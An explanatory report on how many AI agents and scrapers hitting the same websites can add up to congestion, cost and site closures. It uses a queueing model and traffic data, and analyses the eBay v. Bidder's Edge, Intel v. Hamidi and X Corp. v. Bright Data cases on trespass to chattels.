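# Cumulative harms from many AI agents acting at once on shared infrastructure

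## How small loads add up to harm

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task for someone through a series of actions, such as browsing, buying or coding. Many of those actions add work for computers that belong to neither the user nor the company that built the agent. For example, a campsite booking site might have a server that can answer 1,000 requests a second. Tens of thousands of people have each told an agent to watch for a cancellation in August, and each agent loads the availability page once a minute. No agent has information about the others, and each does only what a patient person with a browser could do. With 30,000 agents, the site works normally. With 59,400, it is slow for everybody, including people booking by hand, and past 60,000 the server falls further behind every second. Damage that many acts produce together, when each alone would do little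 or none, is called cumulative harm.

The booking site is invented, but agents of this kind exist. Muse, a personal agent from Meta that uses a browser on its own cloud virtual machine, became fully available on 22 September 2026. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Muse sent 29.1 million requests in its first 12 days to sites that use DataDome, a company that detects automated traffic. The daily pattern matched people using a product rather than a scheduled crawl. The total averages about 28 requests a second across DataDome's whole network, which DataDome says covers more than 400 enterprises, so few of those sites can have had a noticeable increase in load.

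### Agents, hosts and the resource they share

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the outcome. Two simpler kinds of program also send requests on behalf of AI companies. A crawler automatically visits many web pages to build an index, a dataset or a training corpus. A user-triggered fetcher retrieves a page when a user asks an AI system a question. Fetchers and agents are not sharply distinct. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a proposal for machine-readable terms of access to websites, classes a program that fetches pages for an answer engine as a "service-operated agent" and has a separate class for agents that act for one particular person.

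The host is the organisation that runs the server or service. The agent provider is the company that builds and offers the agent, and the user directs it. Load is the work that arrives at a system in a given time, and capacity is the most the system can handle in that time. Many hosts put a cache in front of their own machine, which is called the origin server. The cache stores copies and uses them to answer repeated requests with little computation, so the origin server works only when no copy exists.

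In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on others instead of the person whose act causes it. A commons is a resource open to many users, which heavy use can degrade for all of them. A public website is an unusual commons because it has an owner who pays for it and can block access. No comparable owner controls the agents as a group. Reid and colleagues describe the open internet as a setting where agents operate with no central governing authority and where failures appear at the scale of whole populations of agents.

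### Why delay outruns load

The simplest model of a queue has one server that can handle μ requests a second, with requests arriving at random at an average load of λ a second. A request spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) seconds in the system, waiting and service together. The denominator is the spare capacity, which approaches zero as load approaches capacity. For the booking site, μ is 1,000. The mean time is 2 milliseconds at a load of 500, 10 milliseconds at 900, and 100 milliseconds at 990. Nearly doubling the load from 500 to 990 therefore makes the mean time 50 times as long.

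The same formula gives the delay that one more request causes to everyone else:

1. Each second, λ requests arrive and spend 1/(μ − λ) seconds apiece, so together they spend λ/(μ − λ) seconds in the system for every second of operation.
2. A small increase in load raises that total at the rate μ/(μ − λ)², which is its derivative with respect to λ.
3. The extra request's own time, 1/(μ − λ), is part of this increase. Subtracting it leaves λ/(μ − λ)², the delay that falls on the others.

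| Agents checking once a minute | Load (requests a second) | Mean time in the system | Total delay one more request imposes on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 500 | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| 54,000 | 900 | 10 ms | 90 ms |
| 59,400 | 990 | 100 ms | 9.9 s |

At a load of 990, the new request spends a tenth of a second in the system and delays other requests by a total of 9.9 seconds, ninety-nine times as long. Hardly anyone could notice this delay because it is spread across thousands of requests, at about a millisecond each.

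*Externalities in queues as stochastic processes* (Jacobovic and Mandjes, 2022) defines the externality as the total waiting time that others would save if one customer gave up its demand. It starts from a more general formula by Haviv and Ritov (1998), which reduces to λ/(μ − λ)² for the simple queue. The general formula also shows that the externality grows more than proportionally with the size of a request. At half load, a request that needs 1 millisecond of work adds 1.5 milliseconds to the others' total waiting time, while one that needs 10 milliseconds adds 60, which is forty times as much. The number of requests can therefore be a very misleading measure of harm if some of them are heavy.

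These numbers depend on strong assumptions: requests arrive independently, service times vary randomly around a fixed mean (the exponential distribution), the server takes requests in order, the queue has no maximum length, and nobody gives up or tries again. Delays in real systems can be shorter or longer. Several servers sharing one queue keep delays low up to a higher load, but delays then rise more abruptly. If the booking site may show availability that is one second old, a cache can eliminate the problem for that page, because the origin server then has to answer only about one request a second, however many agents ask.

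Other departures make things worse. If all 59,400 agents check on the stroke of the minute, the average load is still 990 requests a second, but the server needs 59 seconds to clear the backlog and the typical request waits about half a minute. A load of 1,100 requests a second for one minute leaves 6,000 in line, and clients whose requests fail may send them again, which adds load when the server is already overloaded (a retry storm). The usual defence, a rate limit that caps how many requests one client may make in a given time, does little here because each agent makes only one request a minute. Because of these departures, the milliseconds in the table are illustrative, but the shape of the curve carries over to real systems.

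### Congestion, cost and erosion

The delay in the table is congestion, which makes other users wait or get errors. A host that can afford to will add capacity. To bring the mean time back from 100 milliseconds to 2 at a load of 990, the booking site must raise its capacity from 1,000 to 1,490. This removes the delay for users, but the host must pay for about 50% more capacity. That cost is easy to miss because a site that has spent enough shows no measurable slowdown.

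A host may instead close the resource, restrict it or abandon it. This is erosion, and it also harms people who never sent an automated request. Chowdhury cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 web domains whose text went into AI training sets. Sites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay out. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text from the most actively maintained domains that these files restricted for AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than a quarter. The auditors warned that such rules also shut out archives and researchers. It is unclear how much of the increase was a response to load, because robots.txt files list rules without reasons and many publishers object to AI training however light the traffic.

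All three differ from a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server on purpose. Such an attack may come from a hundred thousand hijacked machines, but one attacker is behind it, and it ends when that attacker stops. Cumulative harm has no single author and no intent, and stopping any one participant changes almost nothing. The two can look alike to the host. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) describes an agent that browses products quickly and completes a checkout, which is the same behaviour whether the agent is a shopping assistant or a fraud operation.

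### How much of the traffic is automated

Estimates of the automated share of web traffic depend heavily on which requests are counted. Imperva, a security company, counts every request to its customers, including calls between programs, and by Chowdhury's account put the share at 51% in 2024 and above 53% in 2025. Cloudflare, whose network stands in front of more than a fifth of the web, put it at 57.5% for June 2026, but counted only requests for HTML, the page document without its images or video. Chowdhury warns that the two companies' figures are not comparable and that neither measures AI agents separately.

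Other counts are much lower. FlowingData (2025) quoted Cloudflare's own estimate that bots made up around 30% of global web traffic in September 2025. The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026) reported that Fastly, another content-delivery network, put the share at 29% for the third quarter of 2025. There is good evidence, then, that bots account for a majority of page loads on Cloudflare's network, but not of all web traffic. Their share is almost certainly rising. In March 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted that bots would not pass the halfway mark until the end of 2027, according to Fortune (2026), but on Cloudflare's measure they passed it within months.

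Little of this traffic comes from agents. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in Cloudflare's July 2026 report, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold", but their figure covers all non-human traffic, including search crawlers, monitoring tools and attack scripts. AI bots of every kind averaged 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025, according to Cloudflare data cited in VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*. HUMAN Security, one of the few companies to count agents separately, found that they produced 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, compared with 74% for training crawlers and 24% for programs that fetch current information. Multiplying 4.2% by 1.7% suggests that agents made fewer than one in a thousand page requests at the end of 2025, though this estimate is rough because the two companies see different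 sites.

Pogorelec reports that requests from agentic browsers (browsers that an AI model operates) on DataDome's network rose from 12.5 million in August 2026 to 58.2 million in September. DataDome also counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter, but that category includes crawlers, and two crawlers from Meta account for half of it. The browsers' September total is under 1% of the category's monthly average. HUMAN Security reports that agent traffic grew 7,851% in 2025, but from a very low base. Growth has also been uneven. HUMAN Security's monthly series, *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), shows agent traffic rising 14.8% in June 2026 and falling in July.

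Better counts are hard to get because hosts recognise automated visitors largely by the names they declare. An agent using an ordinary browser declares no such name, so it can pass for a person. HUMAN Security found that attackers borrow the names of well-known AI crawlers to get past filters, which inflates the AI count. Each company sees only its own customers' traffic, and most of those that publish figures also sell tools for controlling bots. A small share of requests can also account for a larger share of the work. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 8.9% of requests went to logins, payments, shopping carts, forms and similar pages, which a cache usually cannot serve.

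The evidence for forecasts is even weaker. *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues, 2025) projects that worldwide traffic will grow from about 100 exabytes a day in 2026 to about 8,100 in 2036 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Its model adds 0.1 gigabytes a day for each connected device and 2 gigabytes a day for each AI agent. It assumes 50 billion agents in 2026 and about 4 trillion in 2036, so agents account for more than 99.9% of the 2036 total. The projection therefore depends almost entirely on the 2-gigabyte figure and the number of agents, which includes chatbots and small software components that few people would call agents. The paper's own survey of earlier work gives 0.5 to 1 exabyte a day for 2026, at most a hundredth of the model's figure for that year.

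Refai-Ahmed and colleagues also report that a change of one percentage point in growth rates can shift the results by up to 30%. Their model adds up traffic but, as they acknowledge, leaves out congestion, so it cannot show the steep part of the curve. They argue, more usefully, that the core of the internet has spare capacity, and they expect trouble in access networks, in data centres and at the points where networks interconnect.

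### Is there a harm, and whose is it?

These measurements cannot show whether a given load does damage, so each case has to be judged separately on two questions. The first is whether there is any harm. An agent that loads a page in place of its user adds nothing to the load, but one that checks the page every minute for a month adds a lot. Some slowdowns are too small to matter to anyone, and some bills are a normal cost of having customers. Harm was clear in GitHub's 2026 outages, but it was the point in dispute in eBay's suit against Bidder's Edge, a site that compared online auctions.

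The second question is who caused the harm and who should pay for it. Two ways of dividing the delay in the queue give very different answers. At a load of 990, all requests together spend 99 seconds in the system for each second of operation. Dividing that time equally assigns a tenth of a second to each request. The marginal measure, which is the delay others would avoid if one request were not made, assigns 9.9 seconds to each, and those amounts add up to 99 times the delay that actually occurred. A host that wants to discourage the next request has reason to charge for the larger amount, but a court that awarded it against every agent provider would compensate the host many times over. Any single user can point out that withdrawing one of the 59,400 agents would shorten the mean delay by less than a fifth of a millisecond.

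## eBay v. Bidder's Edge and Intel v. Hamidi: when a small load counts as damage

In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Bidder's Edge, which let people search many auction sites at once, to stop crawling eBay. Bidder's Edge had argued that its crawler added only one or two per cent to eBay's load, so eBay would hardly notice if it stopped. eBay could not show that the crawler had slowed anything down, but the judge relied partly on the prediction that other companies might crawl eBay too. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California rejected part of the judge's reasoning, but not the prediction about other companies.

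### A tort for movable property

Both cases concern trespass to chattels, a tort, or civil wrong, for which a court can award damages or order the defendant to stop. A chattel is a movable thing, such as a car or a computer server. To win this claim in California, the owner of a computer system must prove that the defendant intentionally interfered with the system without permission and that the unauthorised use caused damage.

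The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law that courts often follow, lists the kinds of damage that count (quoted in Fischer, 2001, *When Animals Attack*). A defendant is liable for taking the thing from its possessor, for impairing its "condition, quality, or value", for depriving the possessor of its use for a substantial time, or for causing bodily harm or harm to something else in which the possessor has a protected interest. The defendant must intend the contact but need not know that it violates anyone's rights.

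The law protects land more strictly than movable property. As Quilter (2002) explains in *The Continuing Expansion of Cyberspace Trespass to Chattels*, someone who crosses a field without permission owes nominal damages even if the field is unharmed, while someone who harmlessly touches another person's car owes nothing. The car owner's remedy is to use reasonable force to keep the intruder off. Quilter also contrasts trespass to chattels with nuisance, which covers harms such as fumes drifting onto land and lets a court weigh the harm against the benefits of the activity. Courts do not do this weighing in trespass to chattels, so the outcome depends heavily on what they accept as damage.

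Courts began to apply trespass to chattels to electronic signals in the 1990s. In *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), a California appeals court upheld a telephone company's claim over an automated search for its access codes. The search had overburdened the system and shut out some subscribers. A year later, a federal court in Ohio extended the tort to bulk email. Quilter objected that courts were gradually dropping the tort's requirement of harm while keeping its name.

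### What the crawler did

In 2000, eBay had more than 7 million registered users, who made about 10 million searches a day. Bidder's Edge had 22 employees and a database of items from over a hundred auction sites. About 69% of the items came from eBay. The companies disagreed mainly about how Bidder's Edge should collect eBay's listings. eBay wanted it to search the site only when a Bidder's Edge user made a query, which is how a user-triggered fetcher works today. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the site repeatedly and keep its own copy, which made its searches faster and let it update users automatically but put more load on eBay.

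eBay allowed the crawling for 90 days from April 1999 while the companies negotiated a licence. The talks failed, and Bidder's Edge stopped when eBay asked it to. It then learned that other aggregators were listing eBay's auctions, and it announced in November that it had started again. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses. Bidder's Edge got round the blocks by sending its requests through a rotating set of proxy servers, which are machines that pass on other people's traffic.

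Both sides accepted that Bidder's Edge sent eBay roughly 100,000 requests a day, a little more than one a second, and Bidder's Edge admitted to 80,000 to 100,000. eBay said the crawler accounted for as much as 1.53% of its requests and 1.10% of the data it transferred during parts of October and November 1999. Bidder's Edge put the shares at no more than 1.11% and 0.70%. eBay also said the crawler's share of requests had fallen to 0.74% by February 2000.

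The evidence of harm was thin. An eBay witness knew of no user complaints about slowdowns caused by aggregators. eBay suspected that the crawler had contributed to system failures but could not show that the crawling and the failures coincided. eBay blamed Bidder's Edge for this, because Bidder's Edge had wiped server logs within days of the lawsuit. Bidder's Edge said it did so because of hardware failures. Judge Whyte thought the lost logs might support an inference against Bidder's Edge but declined to presume harm from them.

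eBay also estimated its loss at between $45,323 and $61,804 over ten months. Judge Whyte found two flaws in the estimate. It assumed that the crawler had run at its peak rate throughout, and it charged Bidder's Edge a proportional share of the cost of the whole system instead of the extra cost that the crawling had caused.

The second flaw matters for any cumulative harm, because a client's share of traffic is a poor guide to the damage it does. In the booking site's simple queue, removing a client that sends 1.5% of the requests shortens the mean response time by about 1.5% if the server is running at 50% of capacity, and by about 60% if it is running at 99%. The opinion doesn't state eBay's spare capacity, so we can't tell which case eBay was closer to, though the lack of complaints suggests that it had capacity to spare.

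### Two grounds for stopping it

eBay asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the defendant until trial. A plaintiff who is likely to win at trial needs to show only a possibility of irreparable injury, meaning harm that money cannot easily put right. Judge Whyte found that eBay had met this standard, and his opinion contains two separate grounds for treating such a small load as damage.

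One ground for counting a small load as damage is that any use of capacity deprives the owner of it. Bidder's Edge called its load negligible. Judge Whyte answered that the company was still using part of eBay's property, and that "the law recognizes no such right to use another's personal property". He thought eBay probably could not show substantial interference "at this time", but held that eBay did not have to.

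This makes the damage requirement almost meaningless, since every unauthorised request uses some capacity. It also treats capacity as something the owner could have saved. A server cannot store idle time for later, so a request that arrives when it is otherwise idle takes very little from the owner. The case for finding damage is stronger when the server is busy, and stronger still if the owner bought the spare capacity to absorb surges in demand from its own customers.

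Judge Whyte's other ground was that refusing relief would encourage more aggregators to crawl eBay, "potentially to the point of denying effective access to eBay's customers". He cited three experts for eBay. One asked what the load would be if 30 or 40 companies adopted the same business model, and another asked what would happen if hundreds of users ran similar crawlers. The third thought that "only a few more such companies" would overwhelm eBay.

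The resulting order barred Bidder's Edge from using any automated program to copy any part of eBay's auction database without written permission. It also required eBay to post a $2 million bond in case the injunction turned out to be wrongful. Bidder's Edge asked for a stay two days later (Boulton, 2000, *Bidder's Edge Appeals Injunction*). The order gave eBay control over access instead of compensation, so any later payment for crawling would depend on eBay agreeing to a licence.

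### Would others have followed?

The prediction justifies an order against Bidder's Edge only if several things are true, the first being that imitators would arrive. The best evidence that they would is that Bidder's Edge itself went back to crawling because competitors were listing eBay's auctions. But the major search engines appeared to respect eBay's request that robots stay out, and some aggregators had agreed to licences that limited their crawling. The opinion contains no estimate of how many auction aggregators the market could support. On this record, a handful of imitators seems likely, but dozens is closer to a guess.

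The imitators' combined load would then have to exceed what eBay could handle. If each sent as much as Bidder's Edge did at its peak, five more would have added less than 8% to eBay's traffic, enough to overwhelm the site only if it was already running at about 93% of capacity or more. Going from one crawler to forty would have added about 60%, a serious load for most systems, but it is more speculative that so many companies would have crawled the site.

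eBay would also have to be unable to protect itself. It could buy more servers, but that is a cost in money, and Judge Whyte had already said that calculable costs are not normally a reason for a preliminary injunction. So the argument needs slowdowns or failures that eBay could not avoid by spending. Blocking had failed against the proxy servers, which supports eBay here, although companies that wanted to stay on good terms with it had accepted licences.

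Even if all of this is granted, imitators would do most of the damage, and they were neither parties to the case nor under Bidder's Edge's control. Judge Whyte predicted that they would come if a court refused an injunction, which is odd evidence that Bidder's Edge's own use had caused damage. If imitation only has to be possible, the argument also applies to almost any harmless use of a website, including loading pages by hand, since it would do harm if enough people copied it. The argument therefore depends on how likely imitation was, and eBay's evidence was weakest on that point.

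A good argument for Judge Whyte's approach is that an injunction is supposed to prevent harm, while damages pay for harm that has already happened. If eBay had to wait for an outage, it might then face forty companies, each of which could truthfully say that it caused about one per cent of the traffic. eBay might never win a lawsuit against any of them. Whyte wrote that California law did not require eBay to wait for "such a disaster". He also pointed to patent cases, in which courts may consider that refusing an injunction encourages others to infringe while the lawsuit runs.

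This defence is persuasive about the remedy but less so about the tort. An order that prevents future harm still needs a wrong by the person it binds, and Judge Whyte used the prediction that others would imitate Bidder's Edge to help establish both the harm and the wrong. He acknowledged part of the difficulty in a footnote, where he declined to decide whether the threat of imitation would be enough for a plaintiff with a weaker trespass claim than eBay's. eBay's claim was strong largely because he treated any use of capacity as damage. Without that view, the claim depends much more on the prediction.

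Other federal district courts divided on how much proof the prediction needs. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2000), a New York court followed *eBay* although the plaintiff could not measure the burden on its system. The court relied on an officer's stated belief that every internet company would do the same if such searching were lawful. In *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*, decided in August 2000, a California court rejected a trespass claim because the defendant's use was very small and did not interfere with the plaintiff's business. It distinguished *eBay* because there was no "specter of dozens or more parasites joining the fray". An appeals court affirmed the result in 2001. The *Ticketmaster* approach seems better to me than the *Register.com* one, since an officer can assert a belief about what competitors will do without any evidence for it.

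### Intel v. Hamidi

Over 21 months, Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent Intel employees six mass emails criticising the company's employment practices. Each went to thousands of addresses, possibly as many as 35,000. Hamidi took people off his list when they asked, but he ignored Intel's written demand to stop and used different sending computers to evade its filters. The trial court permanently barred him from sending unsolicited email to Intel addresses, and an appeals court upheld the order. The Supreme Court of California reversed the appeals court's decision by four votes to three.

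The majority held that an electronic message is not a trespass to chattels if it neither damages the receiving computer nor impairs its functioning. Loss of use must last long enough to estimate, so a momentary or theoretical loss is not enough. Intel had no evidence that the emails had slowed its computers or added any marginal cost to running them. Intel sought an injunction instead of damages, but it still had to show that injury was at least threatened.

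Intel pointed instead to the time employees spent reading the messages and the time technical staff spent trying to block them. The majority rejected both arguments, reasoning that employees' time is not part of the company's interest in its computers and that it would be circular to count the cost of preventing an injury as the injury itself. The second point matters to hosts with automated visitors, because a host whose filters work well may spend a lot on filtering and have no slowdown to show a court.

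In *Hamidi*, the majority of the Supreme Court of California wrote that Judge Whyte's remark in *eBay* that nobody has a right to use another's property would, taken alone, misstate the law on trespass to chattels. They read his decision as depending on the finding that eBay's system would be impaired if many others crawled it as Bidder's Edge did. Intel's claim failed on this reading too, because Intel had not shown "any likelihood that Hamidi's actions will be replicated by others". *Hamidi* therefore ruled out unauthorized use alone as a ground for the claim in California, but left the threat that others will imitate the defendant as a possible basis for an injunction. However, the majority was explaining earlier cases, and did not say how likely the imitation must be or why a defendant should be held responsible for it.

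Justice Brown, in dissent, argued that Intel had suffered a real loss. Skimming and deleting 200,000 messages at six seconds each would take about 333 hours, or 42 working days. This is a simple case of cumulative harm that avoids the hardest problem in *eBay*, because one person sent all the messages.

Justice Brown also argued that Intel should win under the majority's own reading of *eBay*. If the test is what would happen if many people copied the defendant, mass copying of Hamidi's emails would probably impair Intel's system too. Justice Mosk, joined by Chief Justice George, added that Intel had thousands of former employees, some of whom might do what Hamidi did. The majority answered that Intel had not shown this to be likely. I think the majority was right, since otherwise every harmless act would fail the test, but its approach requires judges to predict the behaviour of people they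 know little about.

Both dissents raised a more practical objection about spare capacity. Intel had paid for a system large enough that Hamidi's emails did not slow it. With less capacity, the same emails might have slowed the system and given Intel a claim. Justice Mosk called this a perverse incentive to invest less in capacity. Similarly, if the booking site buys enough capacity to avoid congestion, it may lose its legal remedy even though it has paid to handle the load.

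The objection is strong but perhaps slightly overstated. The majority noted that Intel had no evidence of marginal cost, which suggests that a host might still have a case if it could document buying extra capacity to handle a particular sender's traffic. But a court might equally treat that purchase as a cost of preventing injury, like the time spent on blocking, and refuse to count it.

Justice Mosk also pointed out that bulk emailers cannot know when their mail, combined with mail from others, will use up too much space or crash the recipient's system. Under the majority's rule, their liability can therefore depend on what strangers are sending at the same moment. The same point applies directly to AI agents.

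The majority also considered changing the law to treat servers like land. Richard Epstein, a law professor writing for several industry groups, argued that owners would still allow most access because they benefit from it, and would negotiate licences for the rest. Mark Lemley, writing for a group of law professors, replied that internet users would then need advance permission from the owner of every server their messages might pass through. The majority left the choice to the legislature. Later courts have kept the harm requirement. A California decision summarised by the law firm Severson rejected a trespass claim over unauthorised copying of private legal and medical files, because the copying had not damaged the files or disrupted the computer system. Federal courts have applied *Hamidi* to companies that scrape websites, as in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*.

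### A million agents with one request each

Fischer suspected in 2001 that eBay was using trespass law to hold off personal agents, programs that would search auctions on behalf of individual users. No single user of such an agent sends 100,000 requests, as the crawler did. Suppose a million people each have an agent that loads one page of the booking site, which can answer 1,000 requests a second. If the requests are spread evenly over a day, the site receives fewer than 12 a second, about ten times the load from Bidder's Edge, and would hardly be affected. If they all arrive in the same second, the site needs about 17 minutes to work through them.

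Under *Hamidi*, no individual user would be liable, whether the agents' requests are spread out and harmless or together cause the host obvious harm, because no single request causes a measurable loss. In the second case, the host has nobody to sue for a meaningful part of the harm. Under the any-use ground in *eBay*, every agent that ignored a clear prohibition would be trespassing, even if the requests were spread out and did no harm. Without such a prohibition, the agents might all be acting lawfully. Judge Whyte reasoned that even if eBay had permitted individual queries, Bidder's Edge exceeded that permission by making repeated ones. That reasoning would not cover an agent that loads only one page.

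The argument that others will follow looks stronger here because the others are already sending requests, so the host does not have to predict them. But an order against one user would remove only one request in a million. The injunction in *eBay* worked because one company controlled the whole 1.5%. A host would need a defendant with similar control, most plausibly an agent provider whose agents send a large share of the million requests. It would also have to persuade a court to count the requests from that provider's users together.

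*In the Mood to Exclude* (Atkinson, 2025, revised 2026) argues that courts assessing harm should treat the whole website, not only the server, as the property at stake. The Restatement lists impaired value alongside impaired condition, and AI companies that answer questions with scraped content divert visitors whose subscriptions or ad views pay for the site. Atkinson would therefore treat bypassing an adequate technical barrier as trespass even if the server never slows down. The proposal covers only this tort, not the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal statute on unauthorised access to computers.

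Under this approach, whether the million agents bypassed a barrier would matter more than the load they caused. An agent that got past an effective block could face a claim, while one that loaded an open page probably would not. The loss of value would also depend on what the agents did. An agent that books a campsite brings the site a customer, but one that reads a free guide in its user's place may cost the site some advertising revenue.

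Atkinson is right that a site can lose income without slowing down, but I doubt the theory fits easily with the existing cases. Lost visitors result mostly from what an AI company does with the content after copying it, and the majority in *Hamidi* refused to treat the effects of a message's content as damage to the computer that carried it. Copyright law is a related problem because it overrides state-law claims that merely duplicate it. eBay's trespass claim survived that objection because Judge Whyte saw it as a complaint about access to the servers, not use of the listings. That distinction weakens as a host relies more on lost readers. The loss is also cumulative, since one diverted reader is worth very little.

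*Analog Analogies* (Brady and Stern, 2023) draws on the older law of physical objects to argue that the competing analogies in *Hamidi* reveal a basic disagreement about what the traditional tort forbids, especially about when an owner can get nominal damages or an injunction for contact that leaves no lasting physical effect. This question came up well before email, including in the drafting of the first two Restatements. Brady and Stern suggest that intention and custom could give courts a firmer basis for recognising harm in unwanted contact.

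Under this approach, a court could judge each of the million agents without measuring its load. Opening a public page once is an ordinary use of a website, so it would probably not be a wrong even if the site failed because everyone did it together. Disguising an agent after the host has refused it would be easier to condemn. One advantage is that a user's liability would not depend on how many strangers were online. But the host would have no remedy when the damage is greatest, and custom is an uncertain guide while people are still working out what agents may normally do.

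McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, distinguish between "scale is more", where increasing an activity changes only the size of its effects, and "scale is different", where it also changes their kind. Scale is different only if new kinds of effect appear, so a steep rise in harm is not enough, even if costs come to exceed benefits. They describe four ways in which scale can change a problem: it can affect other people, create problems that did not exist in small numbers, undermine earlier assumptions about costs and benefits, or change which solutions work. Their example of a new problem is sidewalk robots, which are merely annoying in small numbers but could clog the pavement and change the character of a walkable neighbourhood.

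By this test, much of the delay from a million agents is "scale as more," even though it rises steeply near capacity. It becomes "scale as different" when the host responds by closing the page to everyone without an account, because the harm then reaches people who never used an agent. This also changes the choice of remedy. McKenna and Hartzog argue that private lawsuits to compensate individual harms are unlikely to deal with harms that appear only beyond a threshold. This describes well what went wrong in *eBay*, where the judge had to treat a question about many crawlers as a question about one.

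Their analysis does not always favour more regulation. They point out that once an activity becomes normal, people may have enough reason to adapt to it, making the harm less likely. The booking site's one-second cache would be such an adaptation for agents that only check availability, but it would not help when agents are all trying to book the last place.

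## X Corp. v. Bright Data: one company's share of damage done by many

*Hamidi* left it unclear whether the extra servers a host buys to handle unwanted traffic count as damage. X Corp., which runs the social network X (formerly Twitter), raised this question when it sued Bright Data, a company that sells data it copies automatically from websites, a practice called scraping. X said that scrapers forced it to spend over $100 million a year on extra server capacity. In November 2024, Judge Alsup of the federal court in Northern California ruled that this spending could count as damage if X proved it. But X blamed scrapers as a group and could not say how much of the load came from Bright Data, whereas eBay knew roughly how much of its traffic came from Bidder's Edge.

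### From dismissal to settlement

Bright Data sells datasets it has scraped, tools for customers to do their own scraping, and access to proxy servers. X sued in July 2023 over breaches of its terms of service, which prohibit scraping, and added a claim for trespass to chattels that November. X itself sold automated access to the same kind of data through an API.

In May 2024, the court dismissed the whole complaint (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*). On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. X had alleged that Bright Data's acts "diminished the server capacity" available to legitimate users, but gave no facts to explain how. Judge Alsup declined to assume that a scraper burdens a server more than a person with a browser does. He cited the legal scholar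 Andrew Sellars, who had pointed out that a scraper may burden it less, because it may need only one file from a page where a browser loads dozens. Alsup accepted that a flood of requests that forces a server offline might be trespass, but breaking X's terms does not by itself impair a server.

X hired new lawyers and filed a much more detailed complaint. On 26 November 2024, the court let the trespass claim go ahead (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024)). Because of the new allegations about servers, it also allowed two contract-related claims about access to X's systems, which, like the trespass claim, had failed in May for lack of damage. Judge Alsup still rejected the claims about copying and selling posts. X does not own its users' posts, and he held that federal copyright law prevents it from using state law to control who copies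 them. The load on the servers therefore became central to the case. McCarthy (2025), in *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*, pointed out that a company usually needs only one successful claim to get an injunction against a scraper.

No court seems to have tested X's evidence. Bright Data brought antitrust counterclaims in December 2024, and in April 2025 the judge allowed most of them to proceed (Law360, *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*). Two months later the companies told the court that they had settled in principle (MLex, 2025, *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping*). The judge then paused the case while they finished the deal (Eslinger, 2025, *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*).

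*Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping*, an Authors Alliance blog post from early 2026, gives a different ending. It reports that a court "recently granted summary judgment" against X because X could not show actual damage. Summary judgment is a ruling on the evidence without a trial, so it would mean that X's proof had failed. The report is probably mistaken. Law360's history lists no such ruling and ends with the settlement talks. Bright Data did win summary judgment in January 2024, but against Meta, in the same court's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd*. The post's reasons resemble those for the May 2024 dismissal of X's complaint, so it may have merged the two cases. *California Court Issues Another Noteworthy Decision* (2024), by Proskauer, the law firm that represented Bright Data in both, treats them as separate cases.

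Hosts that want to sue over AI agents therefore have a ruling on what they must allege, but none on what proof is enough. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) says trespass suits over automated traffic are still rare and difficult because the platform must show harm or a reasonable expectation of it.

### How a small share could strain the servers

X alleged that scrapers made up 3–5% of its total traffic, but 10–20% at some moments and 99% of the requests at some locations on the site. X assigns particular kinds of request to particular servers, so one group of servers can be overloaded while others are idle. Scrapers also requested content that people rarely open, it said, which X had to fetch from more expensive storage because it was not in the cache. X said that this caused intermittent server failures and a "glitchy, lagged user experience", and that the site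 would have failed completely if it had not bought 10–20% more capacity.

An average over the whole site hides this kind of concentration. Suppose a social network receives 4,950 requests a second, and 198 of them (4%) come from scrapers. The scrapers all want follower lists, which people open only twice a second in total. These lists come from a separate server that can handle 210 requests a second. Scrapers then make 99% of the requests to that server and leave it room for only 10 more a second. In the simple queue, a follower list takes an average of 100 milliseconds, compared with about 5 without the scrapers. If the network could spread the same 198 requests across all its servers, few people would notice.

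But a 99% share of the requests at one location does not prove much by itself. A page with 99 scraper visits and one human visit a day has the same percentage, and any server could handle that load. Bright Data made a similar point with Elon Musk's account: people made 99% of the requests for Musk's posts, scrapers made 99% of the requests for the public profile information, and X had designed its system to handle both. To judge the harm, a court would need to know how busy those servers were and how many people depended on them. The timing of the peaks also matters. Scrapers could make up 20% of traffic at four in the morning without costing X anything, while 10% at the busiest hour might require new machines.

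X also alleged that a scraper sends at least a million times as many requests as an ordinary user. This addressed Alsup's earlier doubt about whether scrapers are more burdensome than browsers, but it compares a business with a person. A scraping company with a million customers who each want one page would fit the description, even if no customer did anything unusual.

### Can extra capacity be damage?

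Under *Hamidi*, the cost of preventing an injury is not itself an injury. Bright Data argued that this rule covers X's spending on servers, because X had bought new equipment that worked as intended. Alsup replied that the harm was to the servers X already had, which were overloaded or soon would have been. In his view, the cost of the new capacity measured how much scrapers had impaired the existing servers. He also relied on the allegation that some servers failed even after X had bought more.

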